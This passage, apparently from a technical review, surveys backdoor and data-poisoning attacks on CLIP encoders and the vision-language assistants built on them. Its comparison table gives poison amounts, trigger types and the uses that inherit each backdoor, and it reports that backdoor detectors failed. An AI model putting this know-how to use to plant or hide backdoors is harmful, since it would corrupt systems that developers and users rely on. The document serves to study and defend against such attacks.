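| Patch on captioned images | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP (Bai et al.) | 9.7% | 100% | 0.10% |
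| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.7% | – | 0.09% |

The three attacks on the image encoder worked equally well whether the embeddings were classified using class descriptions or a trained classifier. Success rates were close to 100%, which left little room for the gap between the two methods seen in 2021.

The retrieval scores are hard to interpret, though they seem reassuring for anyone building a search system. If zero-shot classification labels a triggered picture "airplane", the airplane sentence has the highest CLIP score for that picture, so a search ranking the same sentences would also have to put it first. The retrieval test must therefore have measured something else, but the paper describes the test's candidate pool and metric only loosely.

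A search may have counted as a success only if it returned one exact picture. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures and ten class descriptions, so even a clean model would find the right picture about ten times in 10,000, or 0.10%. If the trigger moved every picture to one class, the model would find the right picture only once, or 0.01%. Both figures match the table, but Xiang and colleagues don't confirm this explanation.

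The audit also tested searches of COCO photographs, and the three attacks on the image encoder had no effect on the results. This is unsurprising, because the photographs carried no patch and the researchers instead added a trigger word to the query, which those models had never learned to respond to. Neither test shows what happens when an attacker uploads triggered pictures to a searchable collection. Searches that start from a picture can inherit a backdoor, as FIDA's eyebrow trigger showed with faces.

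### When the prompt or the captions carry the attack

Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP attack succeeded 100% of the time when both the learned prompt and the noise trigger were present, and 10.0% of the time when only one was. The table's 100% for a classifier on frozen features was measured in the attack's own setup, with the learned prompt still attached, so a new classifier trained on the official encoder alone should not inherit the backdoor.

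The evidence on ToxicTextCLIP is less conclusive. Yao and colleagues reported that 71% to 99% of triggered searches returned the attacker's kind of picture first. In the audit's first reproduction, such a picture was among the first five results only 7.5% of the time. Xiang and colleagues then tried seven variants that differed in amount of poison, training length and caption selection, and the best reached 21.5%. They started from OpenAI's pretrained model, while Yao and colleagues attacked models during pretraining, which may explain part of the difference.

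Xiang and colleagues also tested whether the trigger moved a target picture up a short list of search results. With the first version of the attack, the share of lists with a target picture in first place fell from 98.5% to 96.0%, but the starting share left almost no room for an increase. They conclude that poisoning captions doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of the text encoder. That is true of the models they made, but the results are weak evidence about a successful version of ToxicTextCLIP.

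### A backdoor in the text encoder

None of the five attacks produced a text encoder that carried a backdoor into other systems, so Xiang and colleagues built one, called BadTextTower. The attacker alters the text encoder of a finished CLIP model and releases the result. When a text about cars contains the trigger, the model treats it as one about airplanes.

In the swap test, the attack success rate was 0.1% with the clean text encoder and 99.1% with the poisoned one, regardless of the image encoder. A classifier trained only on image embeddings was almost unaffected, with an attack success rate of 0.17%. BadEncoder shows the reverse pattern.

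The backdoor also worked in searches of ordinary photographs. In a test of 200 queries about cars on 5,000 COCO images, 250 of which showed aircraft, adding the trigger raised the share of queries with an aircraft in first place by 52.5 percentage points. Every triggered query returned an aircraft among its first five results, while no query without the trigger did.

In another test, a clean copy of Stable Diffusion generated 500 groups of six images, and CLIP picked the image in each group that best matched a text query. Each group contained one airplane. A clean CLIP picked it 24.8% of the time with an ordinary query, and the tampered CLIP picked it 100% of the time with a triggered query. A system with a clean image generator can therefore inherit a backdoor from a CLIP model that only ranks the generated images. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also use a CLIP text encoder to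 process prompts, but the audit did not test the tampered encoder in that role.

A backdoor's success in one use is weak evidence that it will succeed in another, as a control experiment by Xiang and colleagues shows. They also trained a version with changes on the image side only. In classifying pictures with a triggered description in the list of classes, this version did as well as BadTextTower, at 99.1%. But in reranking a fixed list, its trigger raised the share of targets in first place by only 21.5 percentage points, compared with 96.5 for BadTextTower.

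BadTextTower requires control of the model's weights, so it doesn't show what poisoned web data could do to a text encoder. Carlini and Terzis mention confirming that such a poisoning attack is possible, but their experiments focus on images. Filters that inspect incoming images would not detect BadTextTower, because its images are clean and their embeddings are normal.

### A different dataset

The audit's classifiers used CIFAR-10, which contains the attacker's target class. A developer may instead use an encoder for a task whose classes the attacker never considered. Li and colleagues tested this case with CTRL, their colour-ripple attack. They trained an encoder on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR and then a classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier correctly classified 55.7% of clean pictures and 20.5% of triggered ones.

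Some of this drop may come from the ripple itself, which could also disrupt a clean encoder. Saha and colleagues found that their patch lowered the accuracy of a clean BYOL encoder by about 7 points, from 60.0% to 53.2%, and that of a poisoned one by about 23 points, from 61.6% to 38.9%.

When the new task doesn't include the attacker's target class, the errors still follow a pattern. Li and colleagues found that if the target was "truck" and the new dataset had no such class, the classifier tended to label triggered pictures "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". A linear classifier chooses

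$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_c\;\big(w_c\cdot f(x)+b_c\big)$$

where *w_c* and *b_c* are the weights and offset it has learned for class *c*. A triggered cat has an embedding close to a truck's, so it gets whichever of these classes would score highest for a real truck. Suppose a truck's embedding scores 4.1 for "bus", 3.9 for "pickup truck" and 0.5 for "maple tree" (invented numbers). The classifier answers "bus", but a slight change in the embedding could make it "pickup truck". This would explain why the errors spread over several similar classes. An attacker who knows the new task could predict many of the errors by showing its classifier a few ordinary trucks.

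The link to a particular class also makes the poison more efficient. Saha and colleagues put their patch on about 6,500 random pictures from all classes. With MoCo v2, accuracy on triggered pictures was 41.7%, about 5 points below that of a clean encoder. Their targeted attack had caused nearly the same loss with 650 patched pictures from a single class.

A developer may not find an inherited backdoor by inspecting their own classifier. Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on BadEncoder models, and all three scored below its threshold for suspicion. They also tested MNTD, a detector trained on examples of clean and backdoored networks, on ten clean classifiers and ten that had inherited a backdoor. It was right half the time, no better than guessing. They suspect that MNTD failed because the attacker had not interfered with the classifiers' own training.

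### Retraining the whole network

The audit kept every encoder frozen, but many developers retrain the encoder along with the classifier. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches under the CTRL attack on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR and two trigger strengths at test time.

| Trigger strength | Part retrained | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Classifier only | 80.6% | 67.3% |
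| 50 | Whole network | 84.4% | 65.1% |
| 100 | Classifier only | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| 100 | Whole network | 84.5% | 71.7% |

Retraining the whole model made the classifier more accurate but removed little of the backdoor. The success rate fell by about 15 points for the stronger trigger and about 2 for the weaker one. However, the experiments used only 50 labelled pictures per class by default, or 500 in total for CIFAR-10, which is too few to change the encoder much. Full retraining roughly halved the success rate of another attack, similar to BadEncoder. Developers therefore can't rely on ordinary retraining to remove a backdoor, and there is too little evidence to predict how much of one will remain.

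If the encoder stays frozen, adding labelled data can make a backdoor more effective. In Li and colleagues' tests, the CTRL attack succeeded more often and more consistently as the number of labelled images grew, because the classifier learned the target class better.

Architecture can also affect how often a backdoor works, so the audit's reliance on ViT-B/32 is a limitation. CTRL succeeded 85.3% of the time with a ResNet-18 but only 38.3% with a ShuffleNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. However, *BadCLIP++* reports almost perfect success across five architectures, so an optimised attack on CLIP may be less sensitive to architecture. Xiang and colleagues did not test SigLIP 2 or an assistant that generates text.

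### Ten attacks compared

The last table covers the main attacks described so far. The amounts of poison come from experiments with very different success rates, so they don't show which attack is most efficient. The final column lists uses where researchers have observed the backdoor or false match, but other uses may inherit it too.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Amount of poison | Trigger | Component affected | Uses that inherit it |
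|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on captioned images | Adds pairs to CLIP's training data | 300 of 3 million pairs | Small checkerboard patch | Image encoder | Zero-shot classification, classifiers on frozen features |
| Replaced web pictures | Buys expired domains | 1,000 of about 400 million pairs | None, targets one picture | CLIP (encoder not isolated) | Classification, an image generator's safety filter |
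| Patch on unlabelled photographs | Adds pictures to training data | About 650 of 127,000 pictures | Coloured square | Image encoder | Linear probes, including on another dataset |
| CTRL | Adds pictures to training data | 500 of 50,000 pictures | Faint colour ripple | Image encoder | Classifiers, including on another dataset and after full retraining |
| BadEncoder | Releases an encoder | None in the victim's data | White square | Image encoder | Zero-shot classification, trained classifiers, the assistant MiniGPT-4 |
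| BadCLIP (Liang et al.) | Adds pairs to CLIP's training data | 1,500 of 500,000 pairs | Optimised patch | Image encoder | Zero-shot classification, classifiers on frozen features |
| BadCLIP (Bai et al.) | Releases a learned prompt | None in the victim's data | Faint noise over the whole picture | Prompt network | Classification with that prompt, including new classes and datasets |
| Two-key attack | Releases a question-answering network | 1% of the attacker's training examples | Patch and word together | Answering network | Question answering with that network |
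| BadVision | Releases an encoder | None in the victim's data | Faint noise over the whole picture | Image encoder | Assistants that use the encoder |
| Poisoned instruction tuning | Adds examples to an assistant's training data | About 200 among 20,000 clean examples | Word, patch or overlay | Language model, and the encoder if it is trained too | The assistant trained on those examples |
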